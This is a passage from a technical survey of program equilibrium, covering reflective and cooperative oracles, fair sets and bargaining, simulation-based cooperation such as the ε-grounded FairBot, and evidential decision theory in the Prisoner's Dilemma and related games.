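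2. Let two copies of B meet, and let the oracle answer queries about each copy as it would answer them about a constant defector. Each copy then behaves as it does against a constant defector, and defects.
3. The oracle's answers are therefore correct. By the stronger form of the existence theorem, one can fix them in advance and extend them to a reflective oracle for all queries.

Two copies of B defect under this oracle, so B can fail to cooperate with itself under a reflective oracle. The argument still holds if B also queries its own probability, as Armstrong's programs do. Two copies of the guarded program never settle on mutual defection, so that program must lose some payoff against a program that always defects, and this loss comes from the error δ.

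The proof fails for programs that can distinguish a copy of themselves from a constant defector when both would defect. For example, a program could read its opponent's text, cooperate if the opponent is an exact copy, and otherwise behave like K. It cooperates with itself whatever the oracle answers, and against any other opponent it gets q, which is never negative. This program satisfies the two conditions in the comment, but like CliqueBot it depends on exact copies. Two slightly different versions treat each other as K would and may both defect.

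A program can also query how its opponent behaves towards other programs. Let T cooperate if its opponent is more likely than not to cooperate with a program that always cooperates. T cooperates with such a program, so two copies of T cooperate with each other whichever reflective oracle they use, and T defects against a constant defector. But an opponent can cooperate with unconditional cooperators, recognise T by its text and defect against it, in which case T gets −1. To prevent this, T would also have to defect whenever its opponent defects against T, and then two copies of T could again both defect. The extra queries therefore help only if such opponents are impossible.

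A third way is to change the kind of prediction the programs receive. In *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation*, a prediction is a possibly empty string of letters, C for cooperate and D for defect. The first letter is a random sample of what the opponent will do, the second is the opponent's prediction of the player, the third is the opponent's prediction of the player's prediction, and so on. *ProbabilisticFairBot* cooperates if the string is empty and otherwise plays the first letter.

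Evaluating a game starts with giving a randomly chosen player an empty string and recording its action. The other player receives this action as its prediction and acts, and the two continue in turn. The probabilities are the long-run frequencies of each pattern. Two ProbabilisticFairBots begin with C and repeat it forever, so they always cooperate. Against a constant defector, ProbabilisticFairBot plays C at most once, at the start. This doesn't affect the long-run frequency, so it defects with probability 1. ProbabilisticFairBot never cooperates more often than its opponent.

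The behaviour on an empty string thus selects one fixed point, although the players receive such a string with probability 0. Without this rule, ProbabilisticFairBot would be the same as K. A commenter on the post objected that an opponent could imitate ProbabilisticFairBot on every finite string and defect on an infinite one. Garrabrant's definition rules this out by limiting how many letters a program may read. But the players would then need to verify that their opponents obey the limit, which the commenter thought would require proofs about each other's code, like those FairBot uses. The same commenter showed that the outcome is not always computable, even for programs that meet the definition, because some of them can cooperate exactly when a given ordinary program halts.

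### Copying by simulation

NicerBot can cooperate with itself without an oracle. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposed a program that cooperates with probability ε and otherwise runs its opponent's program against its own and copies the opponent's action. Later papers call this program the *ε-grounded FairBot*.

When two of these programs meet, the first usually runs the second, which usually runs the first again, and so on. Each program in this chain has a probability ε of cooperating without running anything, so the chain ends with probability 1. The last program cooperates, and every earlier program copies that action, so both players always cooperate. The chain has (1 − ε)/ε simulations on average, or 99 if ε is 0.01.

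Against other opponents, the program cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q, just like NicerBot, as long as the simulation finishes. The earlier proof that two NicerBots are an equilibrium therefore still applies, and the program has the same loss against constant defectors. Reducing that loss makes the program slower, because halving ε roughly doubles the length of the chain. Filan found the repeated simulation wasteful, and Oesterheld replied that a compiler could recognise the pattern and draw the length of the chain at random, without running all the simulations.

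Oesterheld compares the program to TitForTat in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Cooperating outright corresponds to the first round, and copying the simulated action corresponds to the later ones. Any strategy for a repeated two-player game that depends only on the opponent's last move can become a program in the same way, and the program inherits many of its properties. If an opponent can gain only slightly from exploiting the strategy, it can gain only slightly from exploiting the program. The method does not work for strategies with a longer memory, such as grim trigger.

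Oesterheld showed in 2022 that the ε-grounded FairBot also cooperates with programs that rely on proofs, such as the original FairBot. If Peano Arithmetic proves that the ε-grounded program cooperates, FairBot cooperates. The ε-grounded program then cooperates too, because it either cooperates outright or copies FairBot. Peano Arithmetic can therefore prove that if the ε-grounded program provably cooperates, it cooperates. By Löb's theorem, Peano Arithmetic then proves that the program does cooperate, and FairBot finds this proof and cooperates. Playing against an ε-grounded program is much like playing against a copy of oneself, since it either cooperates or takes the same action as its opponent.

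The original PrudentBot defects against the ε-grounded program, because it requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a constant defector, and the ε-grounded program does so only with probability 1 − ε. Oesterheld relaxed the test to require only a proof that the opponent would defect with probability at least θ, and the two programs then cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε. CliqueBot still defects against all of these programs.

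### Three or more players

Simulation becomes harder when a program's action depends on two opponents. Suppose each of three programs acts immediately with probability ε = 0.1 and otherwise simulates both of the others. Each program then starts 1.8 simulations on average, so the number of unfinished simulations tends to grow. Cooper and colleagues show that if ε is below 1/2, the probability that a program ever halts is at most ε/(1 − ε), which is 1/9 here.

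Sometimes a program needs to simulate only one other player, chosen at random. In a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma where each cooperator gives every player 1 and each defector keeps 2, programs that do this and copy the result form an equilibrium for ε up to 1/3. In this game, a player can punish a defector by defecting, without knowing who defected first.

Cooper and colleagues give another game in which players need this information. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives everyone 3, or defect, which gives only the defector 8. Player 1 can take 3 from one of them and give it to the other. If player 1 simulates player 2 and sees a defection, player 1 will not know whom to punish, because player 2 may only have been punishing player 3.

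The programs avoid simulating each other forever by deciding in advance how deep the simulations will go. Each program receives a sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1, and counts how many come before the first one below ε. This count is its *time step*. With ε = 0.1 and the sequence 0.7, 0.4, 0.05, the count is 2. The program then simulates all players with the first number removed, so their count is 1, and again with the first two removed, so their count is 0. A program with a count of 0 acts without simulating anyone. No simulation can go deeper than the first program's count, so they all halt.

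Each program therefore simulates the history of a repeated game and can react to all of it, as a grim trigger does. The same simulation occurs many times, so unless the programs store and reuse results, their expected running time is infinite for small ε, even though they halt with probability 1.

The payoffs these programs can reach depend on whether all the players receive the same random sequence. Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for the case where they do. The programs can then reach any combination of average payoffs that the players could get by coordinating their actions, as long as each player gets strictly more than its minimax value. The programs treat any use of private random numbers as a deviation and can punish it.

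Without a shared sequence, each player simulates a different history. One player may see a defection and punish it while another sees only cooperation. Oesterheld told Filan that the simulated players may seem to coordinate, but this is "complete fiction", because the real players have not coordinated.

Cooper and colleagues use an example to demonstrate the difficulty, in which three pirates have 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects alone gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing. Any pirate may also hire a lawyer. If one does and nobody defects, that pirate gets 9 and the others 10. A single lawyer has no effect on a defector, but if two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9 whatever the third does.

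Suppose the first pirate defects with probability 3/4 and uses one random number to make the same decision at every time step. Each of the other two pirates independently detects this with probability at most 3/4. If they respond by hiring lawyers, both do so with probability at most 9/16, and the first pirate gets at least 10.75 on average. If they respond by defecting, it gets at least about 10.66. Either way, it does better than the 10 it would get by cooperating.

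Cooper and colleagues extend this result to all *simulationist* programs, which use the other programs only by running them. The definition also restricts the inputs that a simulationist program may give to the programs it runs. Otherwise, it could run its opponent against a third program that compares texts, and learn about the opponent's text indirectly. Without shared randomness, no simulationist programs can sustain full cooperation among the pirates, even though Tennenholtz's text-comparing programs can.

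The problem disappears if each player's payoff is a sum of amounts that each depend on only one player's action, because it then makes no difference whether the punishers act together. In the game where player 1 can take money from player 2 or 3, a defector gains 5 and loses 6 if both of the others punish it, so full cooperation is an equilibrium for ε below 1/6. The Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 2q − p and 2p − q also has this form, so simulation can sustain any payoffs that independent strategies can produce and that give both players more than 0.

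Two-player games can still cause trouble when payoffs do not have this form. Suppose player 1 has $3 and may keep it or send it to player 2, in which case it doubles to $6. Player 2 may keep everything or return $4. Let player 2 return money with probability f, and let player 1 simulate player 2 once and send the money if the simulation returns some. Player 2's expected payoff is then

f(2f + 6(1 − f)) = 6f − 4f²,

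which is highest at f = 3/4, where it is $2.25. If player 1 instead runs two independent simulations and sends the money only if both return some, player 2 expects f²(6 − 4f). This is highest at f = 1, where it is $2, so player 2 does best by always returning money. Two simulations cause no halting problem here because player 2's program does not simulate anyone.

Even for two players, it is still an open question which outcomes simulationist programs can reach without shared randomness. Players can create shared randomness themselves if each writes a random number into its program and the programs combine the numbers. No player can influence the result if the others choose uniformly at random. But the programs must read each other's text, and a finite random number can produce only a limited range of time steps. A program at the last of these steps could safely defect, because no other program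 would be simulating it.

### What the oracle still adds

Wyeth and colleagues describe a reflective oracle as a device that selects a commonly known fixed point of the players' beliefs about each other. Two NicerBots have only one fixed point, so the oracle has nothing to select. They cooperate because of the probability ε. No reflective oracle is computable, but an ordinary computer can produce the same cooperation by simulation.

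With the oracle, NicerBot's speed does not depend on ε. The copying procedure needs two queries on average, even if ε is one in a million, whereas simulation would need a chain of about a million programs. A program can also query the oracle about any number of opponents without starting more simulations, so adding a third player does not prevent it from halting.

The most important difference is that the oracle gives probabilities, while a simulation only samples one action. If a pirate defects with probability 3/4, one simulation may show a defection and another may not, but the oracle gives all the other pirates the same correct probability. This is enough to sustain full cooperation without shared randomness.

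Suppose each pirate finds the probability that each of the other two defects, and let d be the larger of the two. The pirate then hires a lawyer with probability min(1, 2√d) and otherwise cooperates. A program can do this by comparing a random number with the results of a binary search, much as K does. None of the three programs ever defects, so under every reflective oracle d is 0, all three cooperate, and each pirate gets 10.

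Now suppose one pirate switches to a program that defects with probability d below 1/4 and otherwise cooperates. Both of the others hire lawyers with probability (2√d)² = 4d, and the deviating pirate then gets 9. Otherwise it gets 14 when it defects and 10 when it cooperates, for an average of 10 + 4d. Its expected payoff is

9 · 4d + (1 − 4d)(10 + 4d) = 10 − 16d².

If d is 1/4 or more, the others always hire lawyers and the pirate gets 9. Hiring its own lawyer cannot raise its payoff either. No pirate can gain by switching, so the three programs form a program equilibrium in which everyone cooperates.

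## Choosing the oracle so that the better outcome is played

NicerBot cooperates with a copy of itself whichever reflective oracle it uses, because the two programs have only one fixed point. In 2017 Scott Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nisan Stiennon proposed leaving the programs unchanged and choosing the oracle instead. Two copies of the pure copying program K have a fixed point at every equal pair of probabilities. A *cooperative oracle* is a reflective oracle that picks the pair at which both are certain to cooperate. *Cooperative Oracles*, the series of forum posts that set out the idea, describes it as taking something like a Pareto optimum among the reflective oracles. The oracle must still answer every query correctly, so the choice matters only where more than one set of answers would be correct.

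With such an oracle, K both avoids every loss and cooperates with itself, which no behaviour-only program can do under every reflective oracle. Two copies of K are then a program equilibrium.

### Fair sets

The 2017 proposal also covers players that follow many rules other than K's. Each player has a *fair set*, which contains the outcomes in which that player does not consider itself exploited. An outcome is a combination of mixed strategies, such as the pair (p, q) in the Prisoner's Dilemma. "Fair" is one-sided, since a player's fair set can include outcomes in which it exploits someone else.

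Player i's fair set must come from a map fᵢ that has a closed graph and assigns a non-empty, convex set of player i's strategies to every outcome r. The fair set consists of exactly those outcomes r in which player i's own strategy belongs to fᵢ(r). The set fᵢ(r) can be thought of as the replies the player is willing to give when the oracle predicts r.

So whatever the others do, the player has some strategy that makes the outcome fair. The demand "I must get at least 0.5" does not meet this condition in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because against a player who always defects, the payoff 2q − p is −p, which is never above 0.

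The closed graph matters too. Suppose each player in Matching Pennies accepted only one side as its reply, and switched sides when the other's probability of heads reached 1/2. Then no outcome would be fair to both. With a closed graph and convex sets, each player must accept every mixture when the other's probability is exactly 1/2, so (1/2, 1/2) is fair to both.

Under these conditions, *Cooperative Oracles* proves that some outcome is fair to everyone and that a Pareto optimum exists among such outcomes. The first part again follows from Kakutani's theorem. The players' maps combine into a single map that sends r to all combinations of acceptable replies. This map satisfies the theorem's conditions, so it has a fixed point, and its fixed points are exactly the outcomes in every player's fair set. These outcomes form a set F, which is compact because the map's graph is closed.

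For the second part, take the outcomes in F that maximise player 1's payoff. They form a nonempty compact set, because the payoff is continuous and F is compact. Among these, take the outcomes that are best for player 2, and continue through all the players. Let r be an outcome that remains at the end, and suppose another outcome in F is at least as good for everyone. It must give player 1 the same payoff as r, since r gives player 1 the maximum. It must then give player 2 the same payoff, and so on, so it is better for nobody, and r is a Pareto optimum in F. This order favours player 1, but we use it only to show that a Pareto optimum exists. The bargaining procedure may choose any Pareto optimum in F.

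### Three bargains

Suppose first that both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma feel exploited if the other gets more than they do. Player 1 requires 2q − p ≥ 2p − q, which simplifies to p ≤ q, so player 1 refuses to cooperate more than player 2 does. This condition defines a valid fair set, with f₁(p, q) = min(p, q). Player 2 likewise requires q ≤ p. The outcomes fair to both are those with p = q, where each player gets p, so the only Pareto optimum among them is full cooperation.

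In the second example, each player thinks it should cooperate 90% of the time while the other always cooperates. Player 1 would then get 2 − 0.9 = 1.1, and player 2 would get 1.8 − 1 = 0.8. If player 1 gets less than 1.1, it insists that player 2 also get less than 0.8, by a tenth of player 1's shortfall. It therefore accepts an outcome if

u₂ ≤ 0.8 − 0.1(1.1 − u₁).

Substituting u₁ = 2q − p and u₂ = 2p − q gives

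p ≤ (23 + 40q)/70.

The right-hand side rises from about 0.33 at q = 0 to 0.9 at q = 1, so it stays between 0 and 1 and the fair set is valid. Player 2 has the same rule with p and q exchanged. The outcomes fair to both players form a kite with one corner at mutual defection. At the opposite corner both limits hold with equality, so p = q and 70p = 23 + 40p, which gives p = 23/30. Within the kite, both payoffs are highest at this corner, so it is the only Pareto optimum, and each player gets about 0.77.

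With these two incompatible demands, each player gets 0.23 less than under full cooperation, but they avoid mutual defection. The rule also gives player 2 no reason to hold out for more, because its best outcome in player 1's fair set is the proposed split, where it gets 0.8. Demanding 1.1 does not help player 1 against a player who insists on equality. If player 2 requires only q ≤ p, the outcome is again p = q = 23/30, and the demand has reduced player 1's payoff from 1 to 0.77.

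This way of bargaining comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose proposal the 2017 posts set out to formalise. A player can accept many outcomes that it considers unfair, as long as the other player does worse with each step away from the fair one. The same principle applies to the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes a division of $100 and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Suppose the responder considers an equal split fair, and rejects an offer of x dollars below 50 with probability (50 − x)/(100 − x). The responder then rejects an offer of $40 one time in six, so the proposer expects 5/6 · 60 = $50, the same as from an equal split, and the responder expects about $33. If the responder rejects low offers slightly more often than this, the proposer expects less from a low offer than from an equal split.

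Such a rule removes the incentive to exploit a player, but the player can still take a loss. In the second example, player 1's fair set against a constant defector allows any p up to 23/70, or about 0.33. The defector could then get 0.66 at player 1's expense, which is less than the 0.8 it could have had by agreeing.

In the third example, player 1 refuses to cooperate more than player 2, and player 2 always cooperates. Player 2's fair set contains every outcome with q = 1, and player 1 accepts all of them. Player 1 gets 2 − p and player 2 gets 2p − 1, so changing p helps one player and hurts the other. Every value of p is therefore Pareto optimal, and the procedure does not determine where player 1 falls between full cooperation (p = 1) and complete exploitation of player 2 (p = 0). If player 1 were K, only p = 1 would be possible.

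### Spectators with opposed preferences

A reflective oracle answers queries about all programs, so a cooperative oracle has to choose for all of them at once. Ordinary Pareto optimality is useless for this. Suppose a jailer has no actions but wants both prisoners to do badly, with the payoff

u₃ = −u₁ − u₂ = −(p + q).

Moving the prisoners from mutual defection to mutual cooperation makes the jailer worse off, so mutual defection is Pareto optimal for the three players, as is every other outcome. Every reflective oracle is likewise Pareto optimal across all possible programs with utility functions, because each program has a counterpart with exactly opposed preferences.

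The remedy is to take account of who depends on whom. A player *depends on* another if its payoff or its fair set can change with the other's strategy, or if it depends on someone who depends on the other. Each player also counts as depending on itself. The prisoners depend on each other but not on the jailer, who depends on them. For programs, *Cooperative Oracles* uses the queries to determine dependence, so a program depends on any program it calls the oracle about.

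A change of outcome is a *stratified Pareto improvement* for player i if player i gains and the change meets these conditions for every other player j:

| Relation between i and j | Condition on the change |
|---|---|
| Each depends on the other | j's payoff must not fall |
| j depends on i, but i does not depend on j | none |
| j does not depend on i | j's strategy must stay the same |

For a prisoner, the other prisoner is in the first row and the jailer is in the second, so moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation is an improvement. Both prisoners are in the last row for the jailer, so no change in what they do counts as an improvement for the jailer. An outcome is *stratified Pareto optimal* if no player has an improvement. If the prisoners require equal cooperation, the only stratified Pareto optimal outcome is mutual cooperation.

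The condition in the last row also prevents trade-offs between separate games. All programs share one oracle, so without this condition a better result in one pair's Stag Hunt could justify a worse result for two players in an unrelated game.

For finitely many players, a stratified optimum always exists. One starts with a group of players who depend only on each other, chooses a Pareto optimum for them, and treats their strategies as fixed. One then does the same for a group that depends only on itself and the players whose strategies are already fixed, and repeats this until every player has a strategy.

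The conditions allow a player in the second row to lose any amount. One reader argued that they together imply that nobody loses, which would make this notion of improvement stricter than the ordinary one. It should then leave more optima, when the aim was to have fewer. The reader later withdrew the argument.

Another criticism is harder to answer. Suppose the jailer must give a bonus of 10⁻¹⁰ to one of the two prisoners and chooses which one. The prisoners' payoffs now depend on the jailer, so all three players belong to the same group. If the jailer's payoff is still the negative of the prisoners' total, every outcome with p = q is stratified optimal again, including mutual defection. In the comments on *Cooperative Oracles*, Garrabrant agreed with the criticism and called finding a better notion of dependence the most interesting direction for future work, but said his research group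 had not found one.

A reader suggested measuring dependence by how far one player can move another's payoff. In this example, the other prisoner can move a prisoner's payoff by 2 and the jailer can move it by only 10⁻¹⁰. The gap is clear, but this measure still needs a rule for how much influence counts. Another suggestion was to require that no coalition of players can make all its members better off by its own actions, whatever the rest do. The two prisoners could then leave mutual defection without the jailer's consent. But this requirement, which resembles the *core* in game theory, can rule out every outcome. If three players divide a dollar by majority vote, then whatever the division, some two of them can outvote the third and both get more.

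Queries are also an imperfect guide to dependence. A program can query the oracle about a player that is irrelevant to it, and so bring that player's preferences into the calculation. A program can also sometimes hide a dependence by running another program's code instead of querying the oracle about it. But if programs that all query each other all did this, the infinite regress would return.

### An endless chain of players

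There are infinitely many programs, and they can depend on each other in a chain with no beginning. *Cooperative Oracles* gives an example with one player for every integer. Player i chooses a number rᵢ from 0 to 1, which is also its payoff. It considers an outcome fair if rᵢ is half of rᵢ₋₁, or if rᵢ₋₁ is 0. Each player thus depends on all the players before it.

If some player chooses a positive number, the player before it must have chosen either twice that number or 0. The doubling cannot go on forever, because no number may exceed 1. So there is a first player with a positive number, and everyone before that player chooses 0. The player just before the first positive one could instead choose 1, with the players after it choosing 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. It would gain, and nobody it depends on would be affected, so this is a stratified improvement. If everyone chooses 0, any player can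 improve in the same way. Therefore, no outcome is stratified optimal for all the players.

The post's formula for this fair set had a gap at rᵢ₋₁ = 0, where the reply jumped. One reader pointed this out, and another showed that the map works if the player may reply with any number from 0 to 1 at that point. As rᵢ₋₁ approaches 0, half of it also approaches 0, which is now a permitted reply, so the graph is closed.

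Garrabrant and his coauthors therefore weakened the requirement. An outcome is *almost stratified Pareto optimal* if, for every player, it is a limit of outcomes that are stratified optimal for that player. In the chain, the outcome in which everyone chooses 0 meets this definition. To see this for player i, let some earlier player choose 1 and let each player after that choose half the previous player's number. Player i cannot improve on this outcome, because its number must be half of one it cannot change. As the player who chooses 1 is placed further and further back in the chain, every player's number approaches 0.

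An outcome of this kind always exists, because for any finite group of players some outcome is stratified optimal for all of them, and by compactness some outcome is then almost optimal for everybody. But in the chain, the weaker requirement selects the worst outcome for every player. The post defends this requirement on the grounds that players only have continuous access to each other's behaviour, so an outcome should fail it only if a continuous change could improve the outcome.

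### The existence theorem of 2018

In 2018 the analysis moved from outcomes to oracles. Each player is a pair of programs, where one chooses its action and the other outputs 1 with probability equal to its utility. The second program must halt with probability 1 whatever oracle it uses. This requirement excludes utilities that jump when the oracle's answers change slightly. A player depends on every player about whom either of its programs may query the oracle, directly or through other players.

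The theorem states that some reflective oracle is almost stratified Pareto optimal for all players. This oracle is also fully stratified Pareto optimal for players in finite groups whose members query the oracle only about each other or about other groups of this kind. Most games that economists study have finitely many players who query only each other, so the weaker notion is not needed for them. The proof applies the argument for outcomes to the set of reflective oracles, which is also compact, but it does not show how to compute the oracle.

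A second theorem connects these oracles with fair sets. It applies to finitely many players with finitely many actions, whose programs query only each other and halt with probability 1. Their strategies must also be continuous, meaning that a small change in the others' probabilities changes a player's own probabilities only slightly. Then, for every fixed point of their strategies, some reflective oracle makes the programs play it. If the fixed point is Pareto optimal among the fixed points, some cooperative oracle does so too.

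Requiring continuity is awkward because many natural strategies jump. A best responder in Matching Pennies switches from always playing heads to always playing tails as its opponent's probability of heads passes 1/2. A fair set handles this jump by allowing every mixture at 1/2, but the oracle's random answers do not always provide the same mixtures for a program.

For example, let player A output the result of a fair coin flip, and let B ask the oracle whether A outputs 1 with probability above 1/2. If the answer is 0, B takes its third action. If the answer is 1, B repeats the query, then takes its first action if the second answer is 1 and its second action if it is 0. Because A outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, the oracle may answer 1 with any probability x.

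| | First action | Second action | Third action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | x² | x(1 − x) | 1 − x |
| x = 1/2 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| x = 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of the two rows above | 62.5% | 12.5% | 25% |
| x = 0.79, which matches the first action | 62.5% | 16.6% | 20.9% |

No value of x produces the average, so B's possible replies form a non-convex curve, and Kakutani's theorem does not apply to them. Reflective oracles still exist for A and B because the existence proof works with x itself, which can take every value from 0 to 1.

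A program that sometimes fails to halt could also produce convex sets of replies, since the oracle may divide the missing probability in any way. But a player who never moves is not a realistic model of an indifferent player. It is unclear whether the second theorem needs continuity. Best responders don't need it in games with rational payoffs, where every Nash equilibrium comes from some reflective oracle.

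### What the choice of oracle can change

A cooperative oracle helps only when the programs have several fixed points. In the Stag Hunt, it makes two best responders choose the stag. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it makes two of the threshold programs described earlier cooperate fully. However, best responders still defect in that game, and K still defects against them.

Even a slight change to a program can remove the good fixed points. Suppose K cooperates with probability p and meets a program that cooperates with probability max(p − 0.01, 0). K must cooperate exactly as often as its opponent, but the opponent cooperates slightly less often than K unless both always defect. So mutual defection is the only fixed point, and both players get 0. K could avoid this by tolerating small differences, but then its opponents would gain by exploiting the tolerance.

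K also misses opportunities for a higher payoff. If its opponent cooperates with probability p + 0.1, up to a maximum of 1, the only fixed point is full cooperation, where K gets 1. If K cooperated 90% of the time instead, its opponent would still cooperate for certain, and K would get 2 − 0.9 = 1.1.

In the game of Chicken, two drivers approach each other. A driver who swerves gets 2. One who goes straight gets 3 if the other swerves, and 0 if they crash. In the mixed Nash equilibrium, each swerves with probability 2/3 and expects 2. Now let each driver swerve with the same probability s as the other, but go straight if the other swerves with probability above 5/6. Each then expects

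2s + 3s(1 − s) = 5s − 3s²,

which rises with s up to s = 5/6. A cooperative oracle therefore makes both swerve with probability 5/6, for a payoff of about 2.08 each.

If such a driver meets a best responder, a cooperative oracle makes the best responder swerve and the driver go straight, for payoffs of 2 and 3 respectively. If such a driver meets one who always goes straight, they crash. This gives the designer of an opponent a reason not to make it always go straight.

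### Reaching a Pareto optimum by elimination

*Distributed Cooperation*, another forum post, describes a procedure players could use to find a Pareto-optimal outcome without an oracle to choose it. The procedure divides the space of outcomes into small cells, and each player ranks them by its payoff at each cell's centre. If one cell is a Pareto improvement on another, every player ranks it higher.

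The players then rule out cells in rounds. A player rules out a cell by adopting a strategy that would never agree to any outcome in it. The strategy must satisfy the same conditions as the map behind a fair set. At the start of each round, a random draw divides the cells already ruled out among the players, and each player's new strategy must rule out that player's share. The player may then rule out more cells, starting with the one it ranks lowest.

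The Prisoner's Dilemma shows why the draw is useful. Splitting the range of each player's probability of cooperating at 1/2 makes four cells. At the centre of each cell, each player cooperates with probability 1/4 or 3/4. A player's payoffs at the centres are as follows.

| | The other mostly cooperates | The other mostly defects |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly cooperate | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| Mostly defect | 1.25 | 0.25 |

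Suppose each player rules out its worst cell in the first round, the one in which it mostly cooperates and the other mostly defects. Neither can also rule out mutual defection, because it would then have no reply to a defector. In the next round, the draw may make each player responsible for the cell that the other excluded. Each can then rule out both that cell and mutual defection by mostly cooperating whatever the other does, which leaves only mutual cooperation. If the draw allows no progress, the players draw again.

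The post proves that while at least two cells remain, some draw lets a player remove another. The last cell's centre is Pareto-optimal among all the cells' centres, because every player would rank a cell that improved on it higher, so no player could have removed that better cell while the last cell remained.

A reader found a flaw in the step from centres to real outcomes. The final cell might give three players payoffs of 2, 2 and 3 at its centre, while the centre of another cell gives 100, 100 and 2.9999999. Neither centre is a Pareto improvement on the other, because the third player gets slightly less at the second. But the second cell might also contain an outcome worth 100, 100 and 3, which is a Pareto improvement on 2, 2 and 3. Smaller cells do not guarantee a better result. The author accepted this and proposed a weaker goal, an outcome from which no change would raise every player's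 payoff by more than a small amount δ. The outcome worth 2, 2 and 3 would meet this goal, since the third player gains nothing by moving to 100, 100 and 3.

### Unfinished work

The 2017 series was planned as five posts, but the last two, on the existence proof and on other notions of dependence, did not appear. Garrabrant explained under *Cooperative Oracles* that a coauthor was writing a formal paper instead. When a reader later asked about the paper because they could not find it, Garrabrant referred them to the 2018 results, which omit the full proofs because of their length.

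Recent research on reflective oracles has not taken up the idea. Kusum proves results that hold for any reflective oracle, and the convergence theorems of Wyeth and colleagues do not need a particularly favourable one either. A cooperative oracle requires a stronger assumption, because the oracle the players share must also favour outcomes that are good for them.

No one has found a general rule for choosing a fair set. The bargaining procedure turns the question of how a group should share its gains into a separate question for each player, which *Cooperative Oracles* calls "still wide open". The fair sets for the Prisoner's Dilemma and the strategy for Chicken were each designed for one game, whereas a best responder uses the same rule in every game. One candidate is the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the players' gains over what they would get without an agreement,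 but no known program arrives at it unless it is built in.

One reader of *Cooperative Oracles* suggested applying the players' ideas of fairness again to the Pareto optima that remain, and repeating this until nothing changes. Garrabrant replied that this would not work in general. In the original game, each player can always make an outcome fair by changing its own action, but a player may have no such action once the choice is limited to Pareto optima.

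The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, has since pursued *safe Pareto improvements*, which do not require the parties to agree on what is fair. A safe Pareto improvement changes how the parties bargain so that all of them do better, whatever their original strategies were. It makes conflict less harmful without shifting bargaining power. The parties may still fail to adopt one, for example if some have already made incompatible commitments.

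## Agents that treat their own choice as evidence about the others

Two best responders in the Prisoner's Dilemma defect whatever the oracle answers, so choosing a better oracle does not help them. The remaining option is to change the rule by which the agents choose. A best responder considers what each action would cause. Under *evidential decision theory*, an agent instead considers what it would expect if it learned that it had taken each action. An agent that faces a copy of itself may then prefer to cooperate, because its own cooperation is evidence that the copy cooperates too.

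### Two ways to value an action

Suppose an agent believes that the other player cooperates with probability q. With the usual payoffs, its causal expected utility is 2q − 1 for cooperating and 2q for defecting, so it defects.

An evidential agent uses two probabilities. Let q_C be the probability that the other player cooperates given that the agent cooperates, and q_D the same probability given that the agent defects. The evidential expected utilities are

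2q_C − 1 for cooperating and 2q_D for defecting.

The other agent's cooperation adds 2 to the agent's payoff and the agent's own cooperation subtracts 1, so cooperating is better if the probability q_C exceeds q_D by more than 1/2.

In the simplest case, the agent gives probability r to the other player choosing the same action as it does, whichever action that is. Then q_C = r and q_D = 1 − r, so cooperating has an expected payoff of 2r − 1 and defecting 2 − 2r. The agent cooperates if r exceeds 3/4. At r = 0.9, for example, it expects 0.8 from cooperating and 0.2 from defecting. A causal agent with the same beliefs still defects, because it uses the same q for both actions.

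### Where the evidence could come from

An agent that knows the oracle's probabilities and both programs already knows q. Separate calls to the oracle are independent, so the agent's own action gives it no further evidence about the other player's action. Both q_C and q_D therefore equal q, and the evidential agent defects too.

The same is true of two copies of one program, and even of an opponent like K, which cooperates with the same probability as the agent. K makes its own random draws, so if that probability is 0.6, it cooperates 60% of the time whether or not the agent cooperates.

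This argument has a gap when the agent never takes one of its actions. Suppose an evidential version of the comparison machine values each action by running the whole world repeatedly until the agent takes that action, then looking up the utility. The machine compares the utilities of the two actions, and the agent queries the oracle about the machine, just as a best responder does.

If the agent sometimes takes each action, the machine halts and outputs 1 with probability 1/3. The oracle must then answer 0, so the agent always defects, which contradicts the assumption. But if the agent always cooperates, the machine never halts, because it keeps looking for a run in which the agent defects. The oracle may give any answer about a machine that never halts, so it may answer 1, which makes the agent cooperate. Always defecting is consistent for the same reason. The oracle can therefore lead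 this agent to either action, whatever the payoffs and whoever the opponent.

If the agent chooses at random with a small probability ε, the machine always halts, and the agent defects whenever it isn't choosing at random.

Real evidence can come from uncertainty about which programs are running. Suppose two copies cooperate with the same unknown probability, which is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. An agent that cooperates should become 90% confident that the probability is 0.9, so it expects its copy to cooperate with probability

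0.9 · 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.82.

By symmetry, r is 0.82 for both actions, and the agent should cooperate. If the unknown probability were equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, r would be only 2/3, and the agent should defect.

An agent that can find out its own probability of cooperating loses this evidence. A similar idea is the "tickle" defence of evidential decision theory, which holds that sophisticated decision makers can break the correlation between their acts and the state of the world by examining their own beliefs and desires. Evidential decision theory would then give the same advice as causal decision theory. Huttegger argues in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* that some processes of rational deliberation have this effect. A reflective oracle makes self-examination easy, because an agent that knows its own program can query the oracle about it.

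Joint randomness is another possible source of evidence. Suppose one of Taylor's correlated oracles tells both players to cooperate with probability 1 − e and tells both to defect with probability e. For players who follow this advice, cooperating has an evidential value of 1 and defecting has 0. A causal agent would disobey the advice to cooperate, while an evidential agent would object to the advice to defect. The evidential agent's objection disappears only in the limit as e goes to 0.

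### Agents that include themselves in their predictions

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Alexander Meulemans, Rajai Nasser and colleagues at Google, bases its theory on uncertainty about which programs are running. It takes up a criticism from Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) that the leading theories of rational agency are "dualistic", meaning that they place the agent outside its environment and connect the two only through fixed channels. The standard example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which predicts its environment using a form of Solomonoff induction and plans optimally.

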